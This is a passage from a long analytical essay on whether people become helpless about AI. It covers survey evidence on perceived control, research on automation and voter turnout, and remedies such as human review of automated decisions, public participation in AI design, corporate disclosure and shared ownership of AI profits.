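Suppose a benefits office corrects 40% of its wrongful refusals when the claimant appeals and 5% when she doesn't. Appealing raises her chance of a correction by 35 percentage points, so she has some control. If the office corrected 5% either way, she would have none, although one appeal in twenty would still seem to succeed. Maier and Seligman argued that animals can learn that their actions make no difference to an outcome, and that they then expect the same in new situations. In the early 1970s, researchers extended the experiments to people, using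 loud noises and unsolvable anagrams instead of shocks.

### Control as the thing that is learned

In 2016, Maier and Seligman argued that passivity and fear are the default response to prolonged bad events, and that animals have to learn that they are in control. This reversed their earlier explanation, that animals start out trying and learn to be helpless.

The evidence comes mainly from rats. Shocks activate a group of brainstem cells that release serotonin, a chemical messenger, and this makes the rat more fearful and less likely to escape. If the rat can stop the shocks by turning a wheel, the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, detects this and quietens those cells. In experiments, blocking the cells prevented the passivity, and activating them with drugs produced it without any shocks. Learning to control one shock also changes how the cortex responds to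 later ones, which would explain immunization.

On the new theory, whether people might become helpless about AI depends mainly on whether they have ever succeeded in getting a decision changed, not on whether they have challenged automated decisions and failed, as the old theory implied. A claimant who had never got a decision changed would be at risk even if she had never appealed, and an early success might protect her for a long time.

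But a rat in a wheel box is in a very different situation from a voter who reads about AI in the news. In the original experiments, helplessness lasted only two or three days. Some effects of shock also occur whether or not an animal has control. Rats that could stop the shocks lost interest in sugar water just as much as rats that couldn't. Distress is therefore poor evidence of helplessness, and a survey in which people say that AI worries them does not measure helplessness.

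Evidence that people were helpless about AI would have to include three things:

- Low perceived control: people expect that nothing they do will affect how others use AI on them.
- Passivity: they stop doing things that might help, such as appealing, voting, retraining or joining a union.
- Spread: they also give up on matters that have nothing to do with AI, as the dogs did in the second box.

To count as helplessness, the passivity must also be at least partly a mistake. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a review of the research, describes helplessness as failing to try to escape when control might still be possible. A claimant who doesn't appeal because her country has abolished appeals has lost power, but she has understood her situation correctly, so psychology can't help her.

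### What Americans say about control

Most of the survey evidence is American, and the most direct comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how much control they thought they had in "whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in their lives". Only 13% answered a great deal or quite a bit, 30% said some, and 57% said not too much or none. The survey also found that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had and 21% weren't sure.

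Many people feel they have little control, and the 57% who said so may be right. A person has very little say in whether her bank, her search engine or a company where she applies for a job uses AI. Pew didn't ask the same question about credit scores or security cameras, so its survey can't show that AI makes people feel less in control than other things large organisations do.

The 61% who want more control still care about having it, and many are happy to use AI when they can decide how. In the same survey, 73% would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. The daily chatbot users Beacock and colleagues interviewed felt more able to shape their own lives. Someone can reasonably feel in control of her chatbot but powerless over her employer's hiring software.

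Later surveys found more worry but didn't repeat the question about control. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Most of that rise happened by 2023, but concern among adults under 30 kept climbing, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. The share of all adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71% in two years.

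The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

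Theusch's remark very clearly expresses low perceived control. It is also roughly true of any single truck driver, just as one vote hardly ever decides an election. In the psychologists' sense, an individual has almost no control over national policy on any subject. People vote anyway, perhaps because they think of themselves as acting with others. Researchers who ask only what "you" can do will miss this, and may mistake a belief that the group won't act or won't succeed for a sense of personal powerlessness.

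People also seem to be getting angrier about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 30% of 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 described themselves as angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. The researchers recruited people online without random sampling, so these figures are less reliable than Pew's. Still, the anger suggests that people haven't given up, since anger is usually directed at somebody who could behave differently.

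### Workers who see an opportunity

Other surveys give a more optimistic picture, though partly because of how they worded their questions. In Economic Innovation Group's *The American Worker Project 2025 Topline* (2025), 57% of 1,512 US workers surveyed in August 2025 called new technologies an opportunity for their own careers, while 26% called them a threat. That question covered new technologies in general. Asked about AI specifically, 31% saw an opportunity for their own careers, 24% saw a threat, and 38% expected it to make no difference. When asked about American workers as a whole, 42% saw AI as a threat to jobs and 28% saw it as an opportunity.

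The pollster who ran the survey discusses the 57% figure in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026). She also reports that young Americans in her focus groups worried about AI shifting power towards employers. People can apparently see opportunity in a technology and still fear losing control over it.

Polls from 2026 differ in a similar way. Fortune (2026) reports that 69% of workers in one poll believed AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates. But about two-thirds of 1,533 workers polled in June expected AI to make life at work worse, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). The polling company Ipsos ran that survey for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, whose own account, *AI at Work* (2026), reports that 51% of workers thought widespread use of AI at work would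 only or mostly benefit owners and executives. A worker could consistently believe that AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates and expect owners and executives to get most of it.

People tend to be gloomier about society than about themselves. The American Worker Project found this gap, and so did a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected it to have a negative effect on them personally. If large numbers of people felt helpless about their own lives because of AI, their answers about themselves ought to be bleaker than their answers about society, but they are less bleak.

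Perceived control can also fall while people become more favourable to a system, as happened in the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues. Like the American polls, though, that experiment recorded only what people said, not what they did afterwards.

### Robots, imports and voter turnout

The best evidence about behaviour comes from elections and concerns industrial robots rather than AI. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, studied voting in presidential and House elections between 2000 and 2016. They divided the country into 722 local labour markets and estimated each one's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots those industries were installing.

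Simply comparing these places could mislead. If unions had weakened in some of them, for instance, firms there might have had less reason to buy robots, and workers might also have lost interest in politics. Chugunova and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, as Nikolova and colleagues did in studying robots and autonomy at work. They used only the part of robot adoption they could predict from each area's industries in 1970 and from how quickly the same industries were adopting robots in five European countries. Local American politics is very unlikely to have influenced either.

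By one estimate, one more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout by about one percentage point, which amounts to roughly a million fewer votes in presidential elections over each eight-year period. That is about 13 fewer voters for every thousand workers, while earlier research suggests that one more robot eliminates about 6 jobs. So the effect seems to reach well beyond the people who lost their jobs.

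Chugunova and colleagues then repeated this analysis for competition from Chinese imports. A one standard deviation increase in exposure to imports reduced average annual household income by $762 per adult, compared with $571 for an equivalent increase in exposure to robots. Yet imports had no detectable effect on turnout in presidential elections and may have raised it slightly in House elections.

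This is about as close as election data can get to the experiment with the dogs. Two groups of places suffered similar losses, but people withdrew from politics in only one of them, so poverty alone can't explain the withdrawal. The comparison is imperfect because jobs lost to imports were mostly in manufacturing, while robots also reduced employment elsewhere. The turnout estimate is causal only if nothing else made turnout fall more in places with robot-using industries. Chugunova and colleagues adjusted for migration, education, campaign spending and the size of the manufacturing sector, among other things, but they couldn't adjust for every possible cause.

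The researchers also used a national survey in which more than 9,000 people said whether they had voted. People whose own risk from robots was one standard deviation higher were about 12 percentage points less likely to say they had voted. This is only a correlation, and it deserves much less weight than the turnout estimate. The researchers had to estimate each person's risk partly from the father's occupation and the region where the person grew up, and both may affect voting for reasons unrelated to robots.

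### Layoffs that seem inevitable

Chugunova and colleagues ran an online experiment with 835 US residents in early 2021 to find out why robots and imports might affect voting differently. Each participant read one of three versions of a newspaper-style article, in which a factory was laying off workers because of labour-saving technology, foreign competition (particularly from China), or a management restructuring.

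| Participants who said that | Automation | Foreign competition | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layoffs were inevitable | 49.5% | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| The federal government could have prevented them | 6% | 21% | 3% |
| The government should do nothing | 9% | 5% | 11% |
| The workers should retrain for a new occupation first | 28% | 20% | 17% |

Participants considered the three kinds of layoff about equally damaging, but they thought automation was harder to stop. Since only the stated cause of the layoffs differed between the articles, the experiment is good evidence that blaming automation makes job losses seem more inevitable. It doesn't show that this belief stops people from voting, a link Chugunova and colleagues infer from the turnout figures.

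The participants who read about automation weren't resigned or passive, either, as their greater enthusiasm for retraining shows. More than 90% of them wanted the government to do something, and they considered voting as important as the other groups did. They also agreed more strongly than those who read about foreign competition that politicians were paying too little attention to the problem.

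Chugunova and colleagues also measured participants' locus of control, which is how far people think their lives depend on their own actions rather than on luck or other people. It did not differ between the groups. Reading about automation made one factory's layoffs seem inevitable without making people feel less in charge of their lives in general. But a single short article is a weak stimulus, and losing one's own job might have a much larger effect.

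Political parties may have contributed to the lower turnout. Chugunova and colleagues found that areas exposed to robots got fewer and cheaper television advertisements during presidential campaigns. Those advertisements were more likely to connect jobs with trade and less likely to mention social security. A worker who stays at home because no candidate has anything to offer her is making a judgment about the candidates, and she may be right. Alternatively, the parties may have spent less because they expected fewer people there to vote. Either way, politicians have less reason to protect people who don't vote, so workers who have already lost leverage at work lose political influence too.

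AI may not repeat this pattern. Robots mostly threatened factory workers and were never much of an election issue. By contrast, Ortutay and Sanders report that AI data centres featured prominently in major races before the 2026 midterm elections.

### Withdrawing from politics or changing tactics

Similar patterns appear outside the United States. Gonzalez-Rostani (2024), in *Engaged robots, disengaged workers*, used surveys from several advanced democracies between 1995 and 2016. Workers exposed to technological change were less likely to vote, feel close to a political party or join protests. The protest finding matters because people who stop voting might otherwise have turned to protest instead.

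These are correlations, and the workers most exposed to automation may differ from others in ways the surveys didn't record. But the link was weaker among wealthier people and in countries with strong unions. One explanation for the role of unions, based on the revised theory of helplessness, is that their members have more experience of getting their way, though a simpler explanation is that unions remind people to vote.

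An older case provides similar evidence. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2024), in *The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation in the Mid-20th-Century United States*, found that workers more exposed to computer-controlled machine tools had less confidence in American institutions. In the South, turnout fell, but third-party candidates' vote share rose. The South was going through a political realignment at the time, so the machines were hardly the only influence.

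Workers in routine jobs have been the main losers from recent technological change and disproportionately support populist parties, according to *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gallego and Kurer, 2022). Voting for these parties is not passive, since people who do so generally expect it to change something. *Personal crises reduce voter turnout* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which Americans who had suffered a job loss, an eviction or financial distress were less likely to vote, but some became more active in other ways, especially when the crisis was a matter of political dispute.

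Automation therefore seems to reduce voting, at least for robots in the United States, but the evidence on other political activity is mixed. Of these studies, the one on turnout has the strongest evidence of a causal effect. None of them measured whether the people who stopped voting had also stopped believing that they could affect anything.

### Expecting to be displaced

McClain and Park report that 73% of American adults under 30 in Pew's June 2026 survey thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. A graduate student in mathematics who shares this view might conclude that AI has made an academic career less likely for her. She may be mistaken, because her expectation doesn't show that universities have cut any posts.

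Even if she is right, a lower estimate of her chances isn't helplessness. If she learns to direct AI systems or leaves for a job in industry, she is acting on what she believes. Her individual autonomy may have shrunk, since she has lost an option she cared about, but she is still choosing among the others. It would look more like helplessness if she stayed, stopped working on her thesis, and didn't apply for anything else. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask students like her what they expected, then ask them a year later what they had done.

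### Do calls for regulation count against helplessness?

Most respondents want somebody to control AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 30% wanted US companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Rutgers survey, 59% favoured strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation.

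The people most pessimistic about AI are also the most likely to want more regulation. In polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said that the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected good and bad effects in equal measure. If pessimism about AI made people give up, one would expect the pessimists to be less likely to ask for regulation.

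Believing that the technology is inevitable doesn't seem to stop people from wanting to shape it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most American adults expected companies to develop superhuman AI, but nearly three-quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the other polls.

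This evidence is limited because it is easy to tell a pollster that guardrails are important. Helplessness is about what people expect, and many who want regulation don't expect to get it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About 4 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI.

Political scientists distinguish people's confidence in their own ability to take part in politics from their belief that the government will respond. The American surveys suggest that people have little faith that the government will respond on AI, but they contain very little about people's confidence in their own ability. Someone may be capable of organising a campaign but decide against it because she thinks Congress would ignore her. If she is right, her problem is political, and more self-confidence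 would not solve it.

The demand for regulation is evidence against only part of helplessness. It shows that most people still think somebody could control AI, but not that they think they could make that happen or would put in the effort to try. Actions that require effort or sacrifice, such as letters to representatives, strikes, appeals and votes cast because of AI, would be much better evidence.

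Researchers could look for helplessness more directly by adapting the original experiment. Suppose software wrongly refuses benefits to people in two towns. In the first town, claimants can get the refusal overturned by appealing. In the second, each claimant is paired with one in the first and gets her money on the day her partner's appeal succeeds, whatever she does. Both lose the same amount for the same length of time, while claimants in a third town receive the right payment from the start. Researchers could then count how many people in each town later apply for a school place, dispute a parking fine or vote. It would be unethical for a government to arrange this on purpose, but offices already differ in how easily claimants can get a mistake corrected, and comparing them might approximate the experiment.

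## Whether appeal, human review and ownership restore control

An appeal gives a claimant control only if she knows about it, is able to make the effort, and reaches somebody willing to change the decision. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, a tenth of the claimants appeal, and 60% of the appeals succeed. The office corrects 60 refusals, or 6% of its mistakes, and the other 940 stand. Anyone who looked only at the appeals would think the system fairly generous.

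Appeals come late in the chain that leads from delegating decisions to helplessness. They let people reverse single results but leave the decisions to the software. A successful appeal may also make the claimant less likely to give up later, but Robodebt showed that it does little for anyone else unless the office changes its rule. Other remedies act earlier. Human review keeps a person involved in the decision, public participation gives people a say in how the system works, and shared ownership might replace the leverage they lose when nobody needs their work.

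### The right to a human decision

The best-known right to human review is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The article has several exceptions, and under some of them a person can ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

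Much depends on the word "solely" in Article 22. If an officer clicks "accept" on a refusal written by software, the office can argue that a human decided. Britain's data protection regulator has said that rubber-stamped decisions still fall under the article, but a claimant can hardly prove how long the officer looked at her file. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and only seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh other evidence.

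The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise between the member states dropped this change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but must still settle the final text with the European Parliament.

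The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can monitor and override them. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (National Law Review) and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay gives a standards committee time to work out how companies can comply. Until the duty applies, an applicant rejected by hiring software can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR but not on the AI Act's oversight requirement.

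Both rules focus on the person who operates the system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that they should focus instead on whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. A conscientious officer could spend an hour reviewing a claimant's file without hearing from the claimant.

### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

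The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A benefits office that requires officers to fill in a form each time they disagree with the AI is therefore likely to make more wrong decisions, even if the officers are competent.

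The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. So Green's conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms may be too strong for experts with time and a reason to care. That exception wouldn't cover a benefits officer who has the expertise but must get through forty files a day.

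Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a system that is right. Green reports that American judges often detain defendants whom a risk-assessment program recommends releasing, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap.

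Whether review reduces errors depends on both kinds of mistake. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. A reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct decisions. Then

errors after review = 100 × (1 − *c*) + 900 × *w*.

Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 right, and a reviewer then checks them all. If she catches 30% of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct decisions, 115 claims end up wrong, compared with 100 without review. To reduce the number of errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 3.3% of the correct decisions. If the software got only 600 claims right, the same reviewer would cut the errors from 400 to 310. The more accurate the software is, therefore, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it.

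Having a person involved can also be useful for reasons other than catching errors. An officer can notice that a rule makes no sense in a particular case, or refuse an order she thinks is illegal, which is the kind of resistance Livermore values. These benefits might justify fifteen extra mistakes, but they require officers who feel free to disagree.

An office can save reviewers' time by reviewing high-stakes decisions more closely than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who watch for exceptions, and people who set objectives and check overall results. Officers could approve every decision about large sums or vulnerable claimants and check the rest in bulk. Somebody checking Robodebt's overall results might have noticed that it kept losing at the tribunal. But bulk checks reveal harm to individuals only after it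 has happened.

### When oversight makes a flawed system acceptable

Green's more serious objection is that oversight rules can help bad systems survive. An agency that wants to use an algorithm critics consider biased or inaccurate can satisfy them by promising that a human will make the final decision. The agency then gets its approval, even though the human can't reliably correct the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who clicked "accept" rather than on the managers who chose the system or its suppliers.

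Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, when sentencing people. The court acknowledged that the program was imperfect but accepted its use because judges kept their discretion. Given the evidence on how judges use such scores, that discretion was a weak safeguard.

Green's argument assumes that the agency would otherwise have given up the algorithm. The agency might instead have used it with no human check, in which case the oversight rule would have done some good. The argument is most convincing for controversial systems that public opposition could have stopped.

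Green would replace this kind of oversight with "institutional oversight". An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and show evidence that any proposed human checks would work. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification. The review covers the choice to delegate, so claimants don't have to challenge the results one by one. Such a review might have stopped Robodebt, because officials would have had to defend income averaging in public. But an agency prepared to mislead the Cabinet might mislead the public as well, and few voters would read hundreds of such documents.

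### Adjusting the algorithm's answer

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants forecast students' scores on a standardised test and could choose to use a statistical model. They were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts, and people allowed only tiny changes chose it about as often as people allowed larger ones. Those who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process, and their forecasts were better because more of them used the model.

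Letting staff make small changes to software's estimates seems to restore the feeling of control much more than control itself. Suppose a benefits officer can change the software's estimate of a claimant's monthly income by up to £20. If 30 of her 1,000 claimants are within £20 of the income limit, she can affect whether those 30 get anything, but the software decides the other 970 cases. If she is like the participants in the experiments, she may be almost as content as if she could change every estimate freely. A manager who wanted staff to stop complaining about the software would therefore have a good reason to let them make such small changes.

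Letting a reviewer change more of an algorithm's decision would give her real control, but it might also make the decisions worse. Green reviews several experiments in which people's judgments about when to depart from an algorithm were usually wrong. Limiting changes may therefore protect the algorithm's accuracy, but it can also keep people from correcting its worst mistakes. For example, Robodebt attributed income of 500 dollars a fortnight to an Australian student who had earned nothing in the fortnights that mattered, and a 20-dollar adjustment would not have helped her.

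Letting people correct the inputs avoids much of this conflict. The student knows when she stopped work, a date the system lacks. If she could enter it and the system had to accept it unless there was evidence against it, she would have more control and the result would be more accurate. The forecasting experiments didn't test anything like this. They gave control to the forecasters and none to the students whose scores were being forecast.

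### Public control over how AI works

A claimant who corrects her own data can't change the system's purpose. Doing so requires collective control, which Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, distinguish from alignment. An AI system can be aligned regardless of who decided how to build it, but collective control also depends on who takes part, which design decisions they can influence, and how much their views change the outcome. Slater's Landru, for example, would be very well aligned, but the public would have no control over it.

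Bachmann and colleagues identify points in the development of an AI system where the public could take part. People could decide whether to use AI for a task at all, what data to collect, how to settle disagreements between those who label the data, and what to reward the system for in training. They might also have views on the type of model, since that affects how far anyone can explain its decisions.

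If a benefits office's software is rewarded for avoiding overpayments, it will refuse more people who are entitled to help. Somebody has to decide how many wrongful payments are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal, and at present that may be an engineer at the supplier.

Suppose five representatives of claimants, taxpayers and staff answer 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20. The average is 7. The person who wants 20 could say 40 and raise the average to 11, closer to what she wants. If the office uses the median, the middle answer, the result is 4, and she can't raise it by exaggerating. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly she feels. Social choice theorists compare voting rules by properties like these, and Bachmann and colleagues want to apply this method to every stage of AI development.

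Bachmann and colleagues don't propose or test any particular procedure. They also accept that most people affected by AI are not experts and would need time to deliberate, or organisations to represent them. Someone must decide whose preferences count for more, and they suggest that a council advised by experts could do this democratically. Their framework can help find decisions that the public could make, but they say little about how to get companies to give up those decisions.

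Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much a company or government has given up:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company or government decides alone |
| 1 | The public gives advice when asked |
| 2 | The public writes the rules, but the company or government can amend or veto them in ways set out beforehand |
| 3 | The public's decisions are binding if they are feasible |
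| 4 | Agreed conditions automatically trigger a binding public decision |
| 5 | The public also controls when and how such decisions take place |

"The public" here usually means a representative group of people chosen by lot. In an early example, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. It trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles in a model it released. This is arguably level 1, because Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers.

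Binding decisions aren't always better. If the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, making their decision binding commits everyone to a poor choice. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, public trust in it, and whether the company can legally or technically bind itself.

Some argue that sharing power can be better for a company than facing regulation, a forced break-up, or the loss of public trust. If that is why companies do it, they will share power only as long as governments and customers can credibly threaten them. In that case, public participation could help people use their remaining leverage well but couldn't replace what they had already lost.

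### What the largest companies disclose

People can't challenge the handing of a decision to AI if they don't know about it. Saeri and colleagues collected 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see what they tell the public about AI risks. Only four of the top 100 companies acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk, and the researchers estimate that 0.4% of the top 1,000 do (confidence interval 0.4% to 3.1%). Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, two acknowledged this risk, while 11 acknowledged discrimination. None of the 21 finance and insurance companies in the top 100 mentioned loss of human agency, although specialists rated their sector extremely vulnerable to it.

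The few acknowledgements vary widely. IBM wrote that AI agents could affect people's ability to think critically, make choices and act independently. Salesforce had a much narrower concern, that its AI might send emails a sales manager had not approved.

A company may act on a risk without mentioning it, or mention a risk and do nothing about it. The sample also covered only listed companies, so it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, outsiders have little information beyond what companies disclose. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. A customer who reads that a bank uses human reviewers can't tell whether they are meant to protect her or to protect the bank from lawsuits.

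Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a common set of risks, as well as those that matter most for their sector and their role in AI. They cite a precedent from climate policy, in which British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after Britain required them to report their emissions. However, emissions are easier to report than effects on human agency because companies can measure them in tonnes. A bank could satisfy a rule about human agency just by stating that it intends to protect it.

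Better measures of human influence are possible. "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of national income, recorded separately from the shares of labour and capital. These figures would show whether people were losing influence while wages were still rising.

### Owning shares and taxing AI

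Davidson argues that if AI does most of the work, people could live on income from capital instead of wages. The warehouse worker owns almost no capital, so somebody would have to give her some. Suppose AI companies in a country with 50 million adults make £600 billion a year in profit. If a quarter of the shares were split equally among all adults and the companies paid out all their profits, each adult would get £3,000 a year. A 25% tax on the profits, shared equally, would give each adult the same amount.

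Even if the public owned every share, people would receive only £12,000 each, so neither policy could replace most people's wages at this level of profit. But profits would presumably rise as AI took over more jobs, so people's income from them would grow roughly when they needed it.

A government can cut tax-funded payments by passing a budget, but to take away people's shares it would have to seize property, which other shareholders have an interest in opposing. Shares can also come with votes. One adult's votes would be too few to affect a decision, so people would need to vote together or let a fund vote for them. If the government chose the fund's managers, the votes would give more power to the government than to citizens. If people held the shares themselves, those who lost their jobs might sell them to pay the rent, and after a generation a few people could own most of the shares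 again. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people could then not use their shares to raise money in an emergency.

Both policies replace workers' income better than they replace their bargaining power. People can't stop production by refusing to collect a dividend, as workers can by going on strike.

Paying people to keep making decisions would protect their leverage more directly. "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors. A benefits office could use the money to keep officers deciding some of its claims. However, finance ministers looking for savings would have a reason to cut the subsidy, because software could do the same work for less.

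These policies depend on political power that people may be losing. A legislature has to tax AI companies or redistribute their shares against the owners' wishes, and later legislatures have to keep the arrangement in place. If voters wait until nobody needs their work, they will have little leverage besides their votes, although pensioners' influence in many democracies suggests that votes alone can protect an income for a long time. Acting early avoids some of this problem because governments still need workers' taxes and cooperation. But the harm is also hardest to see early on, and economists still disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to adopt these policies soon than to reject them.

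### A say at work

People who still have jobs can use the leverage they have now. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives rights to people who work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing apps. According to CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, platforms must tell workers and their representatives about the automated systems that monitor and manage them, and may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. Platforms must also give human overseers the authority to override automated decisions, and must evaluate how such decisions affect workers at least every two years, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*.

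Platforms must also consult workers about significant changes, but a company can listen to its drivers and introduce the software anyway, unless they are able to strike or leave. The directive covers only platforms, so it wouldn't help a packer whose employer uses software to set her shifts. Workers also lose their say over the software if it replaces them.

Workers need information to use any of these rights. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used the GDPR to request their data and defend their employment rights. It also describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the European Commission's proposed changes would weaken employees' data rights.

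### Limiting AI and strengthening people

For society as a whole, "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests both restricting AI and giving people more influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems from owning assets or taking part in some markets. The paper describes such limits mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a limit costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. If the law required the two insurers, Alder and Birch, to keep their human checkers, each would still profit from having the checkers approve everything without reading it.

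The same researchers propose strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better tools for forecasting and bargaining, and a requirement that AI systems used in law or government produce results people can understand. They also suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests as fast as other AI systems act. A claimant's delegate could read the benefit rules, find the error in the decision to refuse her claim and file an appeal within minutes, which would remove most of the effort that now stops people from appealing. But the benefits office or its software company might have little reason to supply a delegate that would tell her the office had treated her unfairly.
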